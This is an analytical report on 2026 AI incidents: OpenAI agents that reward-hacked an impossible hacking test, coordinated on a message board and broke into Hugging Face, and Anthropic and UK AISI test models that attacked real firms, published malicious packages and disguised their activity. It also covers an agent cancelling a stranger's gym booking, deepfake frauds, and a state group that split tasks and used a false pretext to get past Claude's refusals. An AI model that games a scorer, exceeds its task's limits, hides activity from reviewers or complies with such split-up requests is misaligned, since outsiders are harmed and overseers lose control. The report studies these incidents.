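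The two reports are hard to reconcile on this point. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found altered output in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them, and think a grader would have read that kind of transcript. Both could be right if OpenAI's graders and monitors rely on a separate record, but neither report establishes whether they do. OpenAI also reported "little evidence" of attempts to fool human reviewers. *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (Satter, 2026) states that OpenAI did not respond when asked whether that meant there had been some.

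The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. It made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They can't rule out that it deliberately misled them. The size of the message board is probably the most reliable figure, since it depends mostly on counting entries. The figure of 700 attackers depends on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgement of what counted as taking part.

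### Limits on the investigation

OpenAI decided what the investigators could look into. It set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. It excluded the notes in May, the takeover of OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July, and the quality of its own response. The investigators couldn't question the internal model because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. OpenAI also limited how much of the agents' reasoning they could quote, and could remove anything not already public.

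Wijk and colleagues disclose all this, but still call the exercise an excellent precedent and say they found OpenAI's staff forthcoming. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models. They also admit that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their findings.

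The criticism sharpened in September, when Fortune (2026) reported that agents had also used a German wiki as a message board, and that their activity stopped abruptly after people connected to OpenAI visited the site. The researchers who found this inferred that OpenAI employees had probably known about the agents and shut them down. OpenAI had apparently chosen not to disclose the episode, and Fortune connected it to the narrow terms of the Hugging Face review.

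The restrictions mainly affect the questions of what OpenAI knew in May and June and whether it should have stopped the runs. On those questions, the public has to rely mostly on OpenAI's own statements. The account of 8 to 13 July is much less affected, because OpenAI kept providing data when the investigators asked for it.

### Why the agents attacked

Some ExploitGym tasks are impossible because the specified flaw can't be turned into an attack, so an agent can pass them only by cheating. The test's creators did not intend to include impossible tasks, which are often hard to identify in advance. Wijk and colleagues cite the creators' estimate that the specified flaw is unusable in roughly 30 to 40% of the target programs. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

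Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags and could produce the right one for any task. They could have passed by submitting these flags. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that the scorer, the program that marks the answers, would also check their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. They spent days trying to get round this check, which OpenAI's scorer did not perform.

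This led them to Hugging Face, where they hoped to find records of earlier test runs that might reveal how the scorer worked. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to tag the reasons in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators did not check the tags in detail.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
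|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier runs in private datasets | 89 |
| Credentials or infrastructure that agents could share | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

GPT-5.6 Sol also chose a main reason for each agent. For about 60 it was the scorer, and for about 30 it was solutions or records of other runs.

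Wijk and colleagues' account fits the facts better than OpenAI's. OpenAI wrote in July that the models broke in to get the test solutions, and its August report still describes agents that tried to cheat by finding solutions online. But many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution, and the board already had a way to produce the flags. The two accounts overlap, because an earlier agent's record could contain a solution as well as clues about the scorer. The difference still matters in practice, because locking up the answers would not have stopped agents that already had them.

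Some agents had no clear plan. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers wrote that old logs might contain something new and that it had plenty of budget left to help the others. These remarks are better evidence of why the agents acted than the PocketOS agent's apology, because the agents wrote them before acting, but they may still leave out part of what determined the next step.

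### Cooperation and scruples

Because the agents were willing to help one another, the attack grew much larger than any one of them could have managed. One agent with a large budget took over the notes of the agent that had started the board, and sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents recruited volunteers for experiments that would probably make the volunteer fail its own task but give the rest useful information about the scorer. The recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, and sometimes pressured them.

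Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents on the board before the attack, over 90% joined the attack. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that OpenAI found some agents that declined on ethical grounds, but these were exceptions.

Two agents showed scruples even while working from a computer that agents had broken into. One had access to somebody's email account and asked the board whether it could write to the owner of a private dataset to request access. The other vetoed this because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent obeyed. The investigators also found between three and six agents that thought of warning a human, but none did.

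### Reward hacking

OpenAI calls the agents' cheating "reward hacking". Part of a model's training works by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a program scores the result, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. If a cheat gets a high score and nothing detects it, the model learns to cheat.

OpenAI found examples in the training of the models involved. In one, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the set-up that let it read the original, copied it exactly and received a reward. In another, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but its tools could not set the time. The agent found that its browser had unusually high privileges and took control of the machine to change the time. It also received a reward.

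Both examples resemble the later break-in. The intended route was blocked, and the agent searched its surroundings for another one and got the result the scorer checked for. OpenAI reviewed the training records afterwards and found that this kind of probing, and cheating generally, had become more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model. Most of the cheating was milder, such as looking up answers on public websites.

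The message board has a similar history. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and believes they carried the habit over to situations without it. Unauthorised communication stayed at about the same level during the training run, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

An evaluation normally measures a model without changing it, so the ExploitGym agents were probably acting on habits from training, and the test gave them plenty of opportunity to do so. OpenAI found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to end up on the message board. Fortune (2026) calls an impossible task with a lot of time and money "a recipe for disaster".

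The habit is hard to train out. OpenAI points out that users sometimes want an unexpected shortcut, so it is difficult to distinguish cleverness from cheating. The company now plans to penalise misaligned behaviour during training and to set thresholds at which staff intervene.

### An unusual test or a general warning

OpenAI attributes the incident to an "outlier scenario", a rare combination of impossible tasks, very long runs and messages from other agents. It has some evidence that its commercial products are safer than the test setup. When it repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software of those products, the models' tendency to compromise outside systems fell, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more. A second model that reviews risky actions in the products would have flagged most of the dangerous steps. Wijk and colleagues also think it likely that the classifiers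 would have blocked many of the agents' actions if they had been on.

Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran cited the break-in when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US Congress on 23 July, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The bill would require large developers to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the government ordered it.

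The absence of safeguards explains much of how the agents could attack Hugging Face, but much less of why they tried. The agent that tried to get out through Artifactory on 8 May was filling in a spreadsheet. The conditions behind the attack don't look especially rare, either. OpenAI admits that at its scale it can't make sure every training task is solvable, and it values models that work persistently for long periods. Wijk and colleagues note that agents from other companies have also improvised message boards.

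The hundredfold reduction is only partly reassuring. If it applied evenly to the 700 attackers, about seven would remain, and a single agent found the Hugging Face credentials. The calculation is crude because many of the 700 joined only because others had opened the way, and the reduction comes from preliminary experiments.

The incident is weak evidence for the most alarming kind of loss of control, in which an AI system resists people who try to stop it. The agents were trying to get a passing score. They rarely wrote about hiding from humans, and the investigators describe no attempt to prevent OpenAI from shutting them down. But they did try to get round automated security checks. For 11 days after they got back online, OpenAI didn't know what they were doing, so it was in no position to stop them, whether or not they would have resisted.

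The Kill Switch Act might not have helped with that. It would require developers to report only a short list of grave events, and only if these occurred outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". ExploitGym was a structured test, so OpenAI might not have had to report the break-in.

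## AI models attack real targets in badly isolated tests

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in led Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. On 23 July 2026 it began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which one of its Claude models could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, groups the six runs into three incidents, one for each organisation.

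### A test with an open connection

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises. As in ExploitGym, the model had to retrieve a flag, but here the task came with a fictional scenario, such as a job at a made-up company. Anthropic's partner Irregular, which tests the hacking ability of AI models, provided the test environment. A misunderstanding between the two companies left the machines online, and neither noticed the internet connection. Unlike OpenAI's agents, which had to exploit a flaw to get online, Claude could connect directly.

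In one exercise, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target in four runs, found the real company online and attacked it instead. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic considers this the most serious damage it found.

In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 came across fictional instructions for new employees, which listed a software package that didn't exist. The model wrote a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public library of software for the Python programming language. To publish it, the model needed an account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. The model tried several ways of getting money for a phone number, failed, and eventually found an email provider that didn't ask for one.

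Fifteen real systems ran the package in the hour or so before PyPI's automatic checks removed it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. The hidden code sent out the company's credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get further into the company's systems. The model had not chosen this company as a target and had no information about it beforehand.

In the third incident, an unreleased research model couldn't reach its fictional target, so it scanned about 9,000 targets online and got into one company's web application. It used elementary methods, such as reading credentials from a debugging page that the company had left exposed.

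The earliest attacks date from April, but nobody raised the alarm before Anthropic found them on 24 July. It notified the organisations three days later, though it was still trying to reach one of the three when it published. The two it reached had not noticed anything. If Anthropic had not gone looking, the attacks might well have stayed unknown.

### The UK institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access and, like OpenAI, had the classifiers switched off to measure the models' maximum capabilities. Seven models made 122 attempts at two simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of these runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

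In the most serious case, the agent with the false identities, which was running on Mythos 5, researched the maintainers of an open-source project and tried to slip malicious code into it. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent messages and files to real people to try to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. Another agent left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge. Later agents found and reused the accounts it left behind.

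The activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

AISI found no resulting harm, though it says some actions had a limited effect in the real world. A member of the public opened the malicious code, but was suspicious of it and used an isolated environment. AISI concludes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on somebody being alert.

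### What 10 in 122 means

Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%. With so few runs, chance could easily have made the figure higher or lower. The 95% range is about 4.5% to 14.4%, using the standard Wilson method.

Even that range is probably too narrow, because the method assumes that the runs were independent, and some agents used accounts and instructions that earlier agents had left on GitHub. The 8.2% is also an average over models with very different rates. The affected runs were 9 of the 43 with Mythos 5 (21%), 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%) and none of the 44 with the other five models.

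The missing safeguards are only one reason not to apply the rate to ordinary use. The agents' task was to break into something, and AISI had not told them to stay away from outside systems or to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed without going beyond the task. But other agents behaved the same way even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge as intended. Asking a commercial product to tidy a spreadsheet is a very different situation, and AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely the behaviour is there.

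Anthropic's rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, isn't comparable with AISI's much higher rate. Anthropic counted only runs in which a model got into a real organisation's systems, while AISI also counted failed attempts. Most of Anthropic's runs may also have offered no realistic way to reach an outside target.

### Three separate causes

The incidents involved faults in the tests, models' mistakes about what was real, and models' decisions to carry on regardless, though not every incident involved all three. Each problem needs a different remedy.

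| Incident | Fault in the set-up | Mistook a real target for a fictional one | Continued after signs that it was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, four runs | Unnoticed internet connection | At first | Yes, in all four |
| Mythos 5, malicious package | Unnoticed internet connection | Yes, to the end | Yes, after explaining the signs away |
| Anthropic's research model | Unnoticed internet connection | For most of the run | No, it stopped |
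| Mythos 5, AISI's most serious case | Open internet by choice, with no stated limits or live monitoring | Unclear | Unclear |

The faulty set-up is the easiest cause to confirm and fix. Anthropic acknowledges that testing the connections beforehand or monitoring the runs live could have exposed the problem. AISI now plans to use monitoring that can block actions during a run, and will require staff to justify internet access each time.

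The mistake about the target is harder to prevent. Designers try to make hacking exercises realistic, so a realistic company website is poor evidence that the company exists. Anthropic had also given the models false information, and suggests they might have behaved differently if they had known about the connection.

Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution." It then dismissed this concern because it concluded that the environment was staged. It did not recognise the organisations that vouched for the security of its connections, although they were genuine, and it took the year on the computers' clocks, 2026, as a sign of staging. When real scanners installed the package, it treated them as part of the staged environment. The model may have made an honest mistake, or training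 that rewards finishing the task may have led it to favour conclusions that allowed it to continue. Its written reasoning is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

Opus 4.7 is the clearest example of a model that continued. In all four runs, it eventually recognised in its reasoning that the company was real, but it did not stop. In two of them, it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise. The research model ended its attack without prompting after working out that the machine it had entered belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise.

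Anthropic believes the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model's behaviour doesn't match its developers' intentions. That's fair for the research model but less convincing for Opus 4.7. The faulty connection explains how Opus 4.7 reached the company, but not why it kept going after recognising that the business was real. Anthropic concedes that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour.

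Anthropic also sees a hopeful pattern, since only the newest of its three models stopped. But that was one run, in a different exercise from the others, and the company cautions against reading much into it.

AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes, leaves open how far the model in the most serious case recognised that it was acting against real people. The edits that made its activity look harmless suggest that it expected somebody to review that activity, but it could have thought the reviewer was a character in a simulation.

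### Meta, Google and later disclosures

In August Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had also given one of Meta's models internet access during a test, and that the model had exploited a weakness in another company's service. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) cites a report that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it altered the other company's internal environment. Irregular said this was the same problem that Anthropic had already disclosed, and that the model had not escaped a sandbox or carried out a sophisticated attack.

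That explanation makes the incident less alarming as evidence about Meta's model, but it means that one supplier's error exposed outsiders to two developers' models. On 7 August, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, questioning how the company contains its models and authorises tests with weaker safeguards.

Much less is public about Google. On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, listed Google DeepMind among organisations whose agents had caused incidents through loss of control, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Being on the list doesn't show what a Google model did or whether the incident resembled the others.

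Anthropic disclosed further activity by its agents on outside websites in October. Willison quotes a New York Times report, based on two sources, that the agents submitted 20 visa applications through a form on the US State Department's website. All were incomplete, and the department did not process them.

### A gym booking in Australia

One reported case happened outside testing. An Australian man named Andrew asked his AI agent, OpenClaw, to book gym classes, and it found a way to book him in weeks ahead of the normal limit. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the reply, in which the agent said that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and that it had tested this on the person in first place.

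Andrew had asked whether something was possible, and the agent tested it by doing it. The test worked, so a stranger lost their place. When Andrew asked the agent to undo this, it replied that it couldn't add the person back, ACS reports. The harm was trivial, but neither a simulation nor a hacking assignment can explain it.

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber-intelligence agency, treated the episode as a warning. ASD (2026) calls the behaviour specification gaming, a specification failure in which a system exploits a loophole in its goal. It advises people to approve an agent's actions themselves, especially those that affect others. The agency relied on a report by ABC News, and Andrew works for a company that sells AI products, so the case is less well documented than the laboratories' own incidents.

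### The European Commission and the research exemption

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office found the documents they volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, which ones affected European companies, and how the two developers have changed their risk assessments since.

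It is disputed whether the Act applies. It exempts research, testing and development on models not yet on the market. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, argues that it "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He says the Act's drafters never imagined agents escaping from a test, and that it is a stretch to call an escaped agent a product in service.

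Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) also reports an unnamed Commission official's reply. The official said the Commission won't enforce the AI Act during testing, but the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission separately told MLex (2026) that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants a clearer answer. He says the Act needs updating if the testing exemption does cover escaped models.

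The official's argument applies better to OpenAI's case than to Anthropic's. Hugging Face has European customers, but Anthropic has not named the three organisations its models entered, and any impact on the EU market is not yet known. Scannell's argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, than for the unreleased model that most of the Hugging Face attackers ran on.

A third approach avoids the question of whether an escaped agent is a product. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks of developing them, and the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to do so. People familiar with the matter described this possibility in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. This route looks more promising, though the companies could still argue that the exemption covers internal research.

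Bloomberg's sources said on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. The Commission has publicly confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies, which arrived on 24 November according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des*. If it finds a breach, it can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

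## Criminals use an AI-made video call to steal from a company

In January 2024 criminals stole about HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) from the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering and design firm. They persuaded an employee to send the money by holding a video call in which AI imitated his colleagues. This is a clear case of misuse, because people chose the victim, wrote the messages and collected the money. The AI did nothing on its own initiative, unlike the agents in the hacking tests.

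Hong Kong's police described the fraud in February 2024 without naming the company. Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim.

### The meeting

In mid-January the employee, who worked in the finance department, received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in Britain, according to the police account in the South China Morning Post. Prakash (2024) reports in *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm* that he was suspicious at first. Then he joined a video conference, saw what looked like the chief financial officer and several other colleagues, and put his doubts aside.

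Over about a week he made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts, averaging roughly US$1.7 million each. He discovered the fraud when he checked with head office in Britain. The money had already gone when the police received a report on 29 January, according to their statement in Hong Kong Free Press (2024).

The meeting was probably prerecorded. Hong Kong police concluded that the criminals made the video beforehand from public clips of the executives, according to *LCQ9*, the government's written answer to a legislator in June 2024. Nobody on the screen responded to the employee. The fake chief financial officer gave instructions, ended the meeting on a pretext and sent more instructions by instant message.

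Some details are less certain. A police superintendent said the criminals had impersonated everyone on the call except the victim, but The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that they had also told other employees to attend. Both could be true if those employees didn't join. It's also unclear how much of the video was AI-generated. IBTimes UK's *Company Loses $25 Million in Deepfake Scam* quotes the superintendent as believing that the criminals added AI voices to downloaded videos, whereas Arup says both the voices and the images were fake.

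Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, calls the fraud "technology-enhanced social engineering" in the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025). Social engineering means tricking people into handing over money or access. Greig says the criminals compromised none of Arup's systems, so they didn't need the skills of intruders who use AI to break into networks. Afterwards he tried to make a live deepfake of himself with open-source software. The attempt took about 45 minutes, and the result wasn't very convincing. A recorded deepfake avoids the difficulty of imitating somebody live, but it can't answer questions.

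The police had made no arrests by early February and were still investigating in June. In May 2024 criminals used much the same method on a multinational trading company. A fake chief financial officer contacted an employee on WhatsApp, held a video conference with them for nearly 30 minutes and obtained almost HK$4 million.

### Recognising the boss

Companies protect payments with passwords and access rights, but the Arup employee had those legitimately. He had to decide whether the instruction really came from his superior, and he relied on the faces and voices on the call. Until recently these were good evidence, because it was very hard to fake one colleague on video, let alone several.

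Posing as senior staff also helped the criminals. A senior police inspector told The Standard that fraudsters like to pose as supervisors because subordinates generally don't interrupt them. They also leave the meeting quickly so that nobody asks for clarification.

The police advise people to ask a caller to turn their head, or to test the caller's identity through conversation. Either test would probably have exposed the Arup recording. But both tests depend on flaws in the imitation, and imitations have improved a great deal, as Palmer (2026) argues in *The Hundred Million Dollar Heist and the Growing Problem of Deepfake Attacks*. A company shouldn't rely on its staff to spot fake callers.

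Calling the executive back on a known number exposes the fraud however good the imitation is. The employee ends the call, looks up the executive in the company directory and dials the number listed there. The criminals don't control the directory, so the call reaches the real executive, who has never heard of the transaction. The Arup employee uncovered the fraud in much the same way, by checking with head office, but only after making fifteen payments.

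Requiring a second person to approve the transfers could also have stopped them. The police describe one employee authorising the transfers. If Arup did require a second approval, that check failed, perhaps because the approver relied on the same fake instructions. A second approver needs some evidence that doesn't come from the person who made the request.

### Fake lawyers

Criminals have since learned to fake the second check as well. On 5 November 2026 US prosecutors made public an indictment accusing three men of stealing about $129 million from companies around the world. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) states that police arrested two of them in Spain and one in Britain between June and September. Extradition requests are pending, so the men have not yet been tried.

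Biometric Update's *Deepfake CEOs, stolen lawyer identities fuel alleged $129M fraud* describes the method, which prosecutors say was used from July 2024 to February 2026. The group looked for accounting staff authorised to approve large transfers. It sent them a message, supposedly from their chief executive, about a confidential deal such as an acquisition, and asked them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. A phone or video call followed, in which AI imitated the chief executive's voice and sometimes face. The fake executive then referred the employee to another impostor, who posed as a lawyer at an international firm and supplied the payment details.

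The lawyer's confirmation looked independent, but the opinion piece *The Boss Was Fake. So Was the Lawyer* (PJ Media, 2026) points out that it came from somebody the caller had introduced. The group generally used the names of real lawyers, so an employee who looked one up would have found a real person at a real firm. Only a call to the firm's published number would have revealed the fraud.

The fraud relied only partly on AI. The non-disclosure agreement made it harder for the employee to ask anyone else. One defendant, who mostly played British lawyers, kept a handwritten script with lines to stop victims from discussing the calls with colleagues, according to Help Net Security's *Trio accused of using deepfake CEOs and bogus lawyers to scam businesses* (2026).

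Prosecutors name six thefts that add up to about $32 million, a quarter of the alleged total. The victims include two hospital systems, a bank and a pet food company. The group targeted thousands of companies, according to The Korea Times' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs, attorneys* (2026), so the great majority of its approaches probably failed. In October 2024, the back office of a New York investment bank stopped a payment of about $2.85 million that an employee had already authorised. This is the best evidence in these cases that a second check works, although why the back office intervened isn't public.

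Involving a second department did not stop a fraud at Fideuram, the private bank of the Italian group Intesa Sanpaolo. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) made the case public in September, and Gulf News' *Fake executives, cloned voice* gives the account of Reuters' two unnamed sources. In February, Fideuram's chairman received a WhatsApp message that seemed to be from Intesa's chief executive, asking for urgent help with an overseas transaction. Someone then phoned him in the cloned voice of a senior lawyer and confirmed the request. The chairman asked the finance department to make the transfers, and it sent about €95 million, mainly to China and Hong Kong.

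If the finance staff had called the chairman back, he would have confirmed the instruction, because he believed it himself. A call from the chairman to Intesa's chief executive would have stopped the fraud. A rule requiring only junior staff to verify instructions would not have prevented it.

Authorities in several countries reportedly helped recover about €53 million, and about €36 million is reportedly still missing. The remaining €6 million or so of the original sum is unexplained. Intesa and Fideuram declined to comment. The recovery is a reason to report such frauds quickly, but holding a payment for an hour is much easier than tracing it after someone has converted it into cryptocurrency.

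Verification slows a business down, and calling a chief executive to confirm his identity can be embarrassing. PJ Media argues that management must support an employee who stops a transfer to check it, even when the instruction turns out to be real. Otherwise, employees are unlikely to follow the written rule when an impatient boss calls.

### What the FBI's figures measure

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) takes reports of online crime from the public. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) was the first to count AI-related complaints separately. It counted 22,364, with losses of $893 million. The marketing news site PPC Land gives the breakdown for business email compromise, in which criminals typically pose as an executive or supplier to divert a company's payments. This is the category closest to the Arup fraud.

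| Complaints to IC3 in 2025 | Reported losses | Losses in AI-related complaints | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3.0 billion | $30.3 million | 1.0% |

The FBI labels a complaint of any type "AI-related" if it refers to AI. This usually means that the victim thought AI was involved, and nobody need have examined the recording or message. The label therefore misses cases where the victim never learns that the voice on the phone was synthetic, and it can include fake investment schemes in which the criminals claimed to have an AI trading program but used no AI.

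iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI has said the AI figures may be too low. This seems very likely for business email compromise. Arup alone lost nearly as much as the $30.3 million the FBI attributes to a whole year of AI-related cases. The five American companies named in the November indictment lost about $20 million between them, though over a longer period. Companies may also report to the police or an FBI field office and never appear in IC3's count.

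beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, puts the real cost of online crime in 2025 at $148.2 billion, including $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud. Both figures are about seven times the FBI's. The group seems to have multiplied the FBI's figures to allow for crimes that victims don't report, so its AI estimate is no more reliable than the FBI's labelling of crimes as AI-enabled.

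Other counts differ widely because they measure different things. A Gartner survey cited by Help Net Security found that 41% of corporate security chiefs had seen at least one deepfake incident on an employee's audio call in the past 12 months, and 36% on a video call. These figures measure the share of companies affected at least once, not how much money they lost, if any. By contrast, the Hong Kong government told legislators that the city's police received three deepfake fraud cases between January and November 2024. The city had 20,760 deception cases of all kinds in the first half of 2025.

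### New crime or cheaper fraud

Jamie McDonald, the US attorney whose office brought the November case, calls AI-enabled crime an "emerging threat". There is some reason to call it new. Before the Arup case, the Hong Kong police had never seen a fake video conference used in this kind of fraud. A gang they broke up in 2023 had used an AI face-swapping program and stolen identities to apply for online loans. Both frauds depended on faking a live face well enough to pass as someone else, which criminals could seldom do before.

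Greig takes the opposite view, that people have always deceived others for gain and "deepfake" just means somebody successfully pretended to be somebody else. The FBI has also said that people have manipulated video and audio for decades, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. Greig's view mostly fits the law, since the three men in the November case face charges of wire fraud, identity theft and money laundering, none of which needed a new statute.

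The loss figures also support the older explanation, at least up to 2025. Losses reported to IC3 rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, and ChatGPT was released only at the end of that period. They rose by another $4.3 billion between 2024 and 2025. Even if none of the $893 million in AI-related losses would have occurred without AI, they would account for only about a fifth of that increase, although undercounting could make the true share larger.

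An old kind of fraud can still grow a great deal if it becomes cheaper and more convincing, because criminals can try it more often and succeed in more of their attempts. The $129 million scheme shows how few successes a group needs when it can approach thousands of companies. The FBI has published only one year of AI-related figures, so they don't yet show how fast AI's share of fraud is growing.

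## A state-backed group uses an AI agent to spy

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that somebody was using its coding tool, Claude Code, to break into companies and government agencies. It blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. Nearly everything public about the operation comes from Anthropic, mainly from its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November.

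The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions but gave no exact number and named no victims. Some coverage confused targets with victims. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, for example, described at least 30 breaches, although most of the attempts failed.

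This was misuse, like the Arup fraud, but the Arup criminals used AI to make a video, while GTG-1002 used it to do most of the hacking.

### What people still decided

The group built a framework, a program that gave Claude its tasks, kept track of progress and used each result to set the next task. Several copies of Claude worked on different targets at the same time. Anthropic's account of who did what comes down to this:

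| Stage | Claude's part | People's part |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Almost none | Chose the organisations |
| Surveying a target and breaking in | Looked for weaknesses, prepared an attack and carried it out after approval (1 to 4 hours in Anthropic's example) | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack (2 to 10 minutes) |
| Getting further inside | Collected credentials and worked out what each one opened | Reviewed the credentials and authorised their use |
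| Stealing data | Extracted data and sorted it by intelligence value (2 to 6 hours) | Approved what to take (5 to 20 minutes) |
| Keeping records | Documented the whole operation | Almost none |

Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the "tactical work", meaning the hands-on hacking, based on the pace and volume of requests and on patterns of activity. In a shorter summary, Anthropic makes the larger claim that AI did 80 to 90% of the whole campaign. Choosing the targets and building the framework may have been a small share of the steps, but they were essential. Anthropic also sees only what people do with Claude, so it could not count work that the group did elsewhere. The figure is best read as a rough share of the hacking steps.

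Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, gave Congress another, preliminary estimate in December 2025. He said Claude had done the work of a ten-person team under one human operator, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's hearing record, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

A rough calculation suggests that it's plausible. Anthropic's summary says people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. If each target counts as one campaign, 30 targets would need 120 to 180 decisions. At 2 to 20 minutes each, that is 4 to 60 hours of work. Approvals probably took less time than this because many attempts failed early, but the calculation leaves out the time people spent building the framework and checking Claude's results.

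Anthropic first wrote in its summary that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this the next day to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. Even that rate is too fast for a person working by hand, though ordinary scanning software is much faster.

### How small tasks hide a purpose

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with attacks, so the group hid the purpose of its requests. The operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms testing their clients' defences. They also divided the operation into small technical tasks and spread these over many accounts, so that each copy of Claude received only part of the operation.

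This works because a model can judge a request only from the information it has. Companies pay security testers to break into their systems, and a tester and a spy ask for many of the same things. They differ in whether the owner has given permission and in what they do with the results, but a model can't see either from a request for a single step. Similarly, if someone gave ten translators one sentence each of a ransom note, most of them would see nothing wrong.

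Mythos 5 also acted on a false belief in Anthropic's badly isolated tests, when it attacked real systems after concluding that the systems were staged. A mistake in the set-up misled the model in those tests, whereas GTG-1002 misled its AI agent on purpose.

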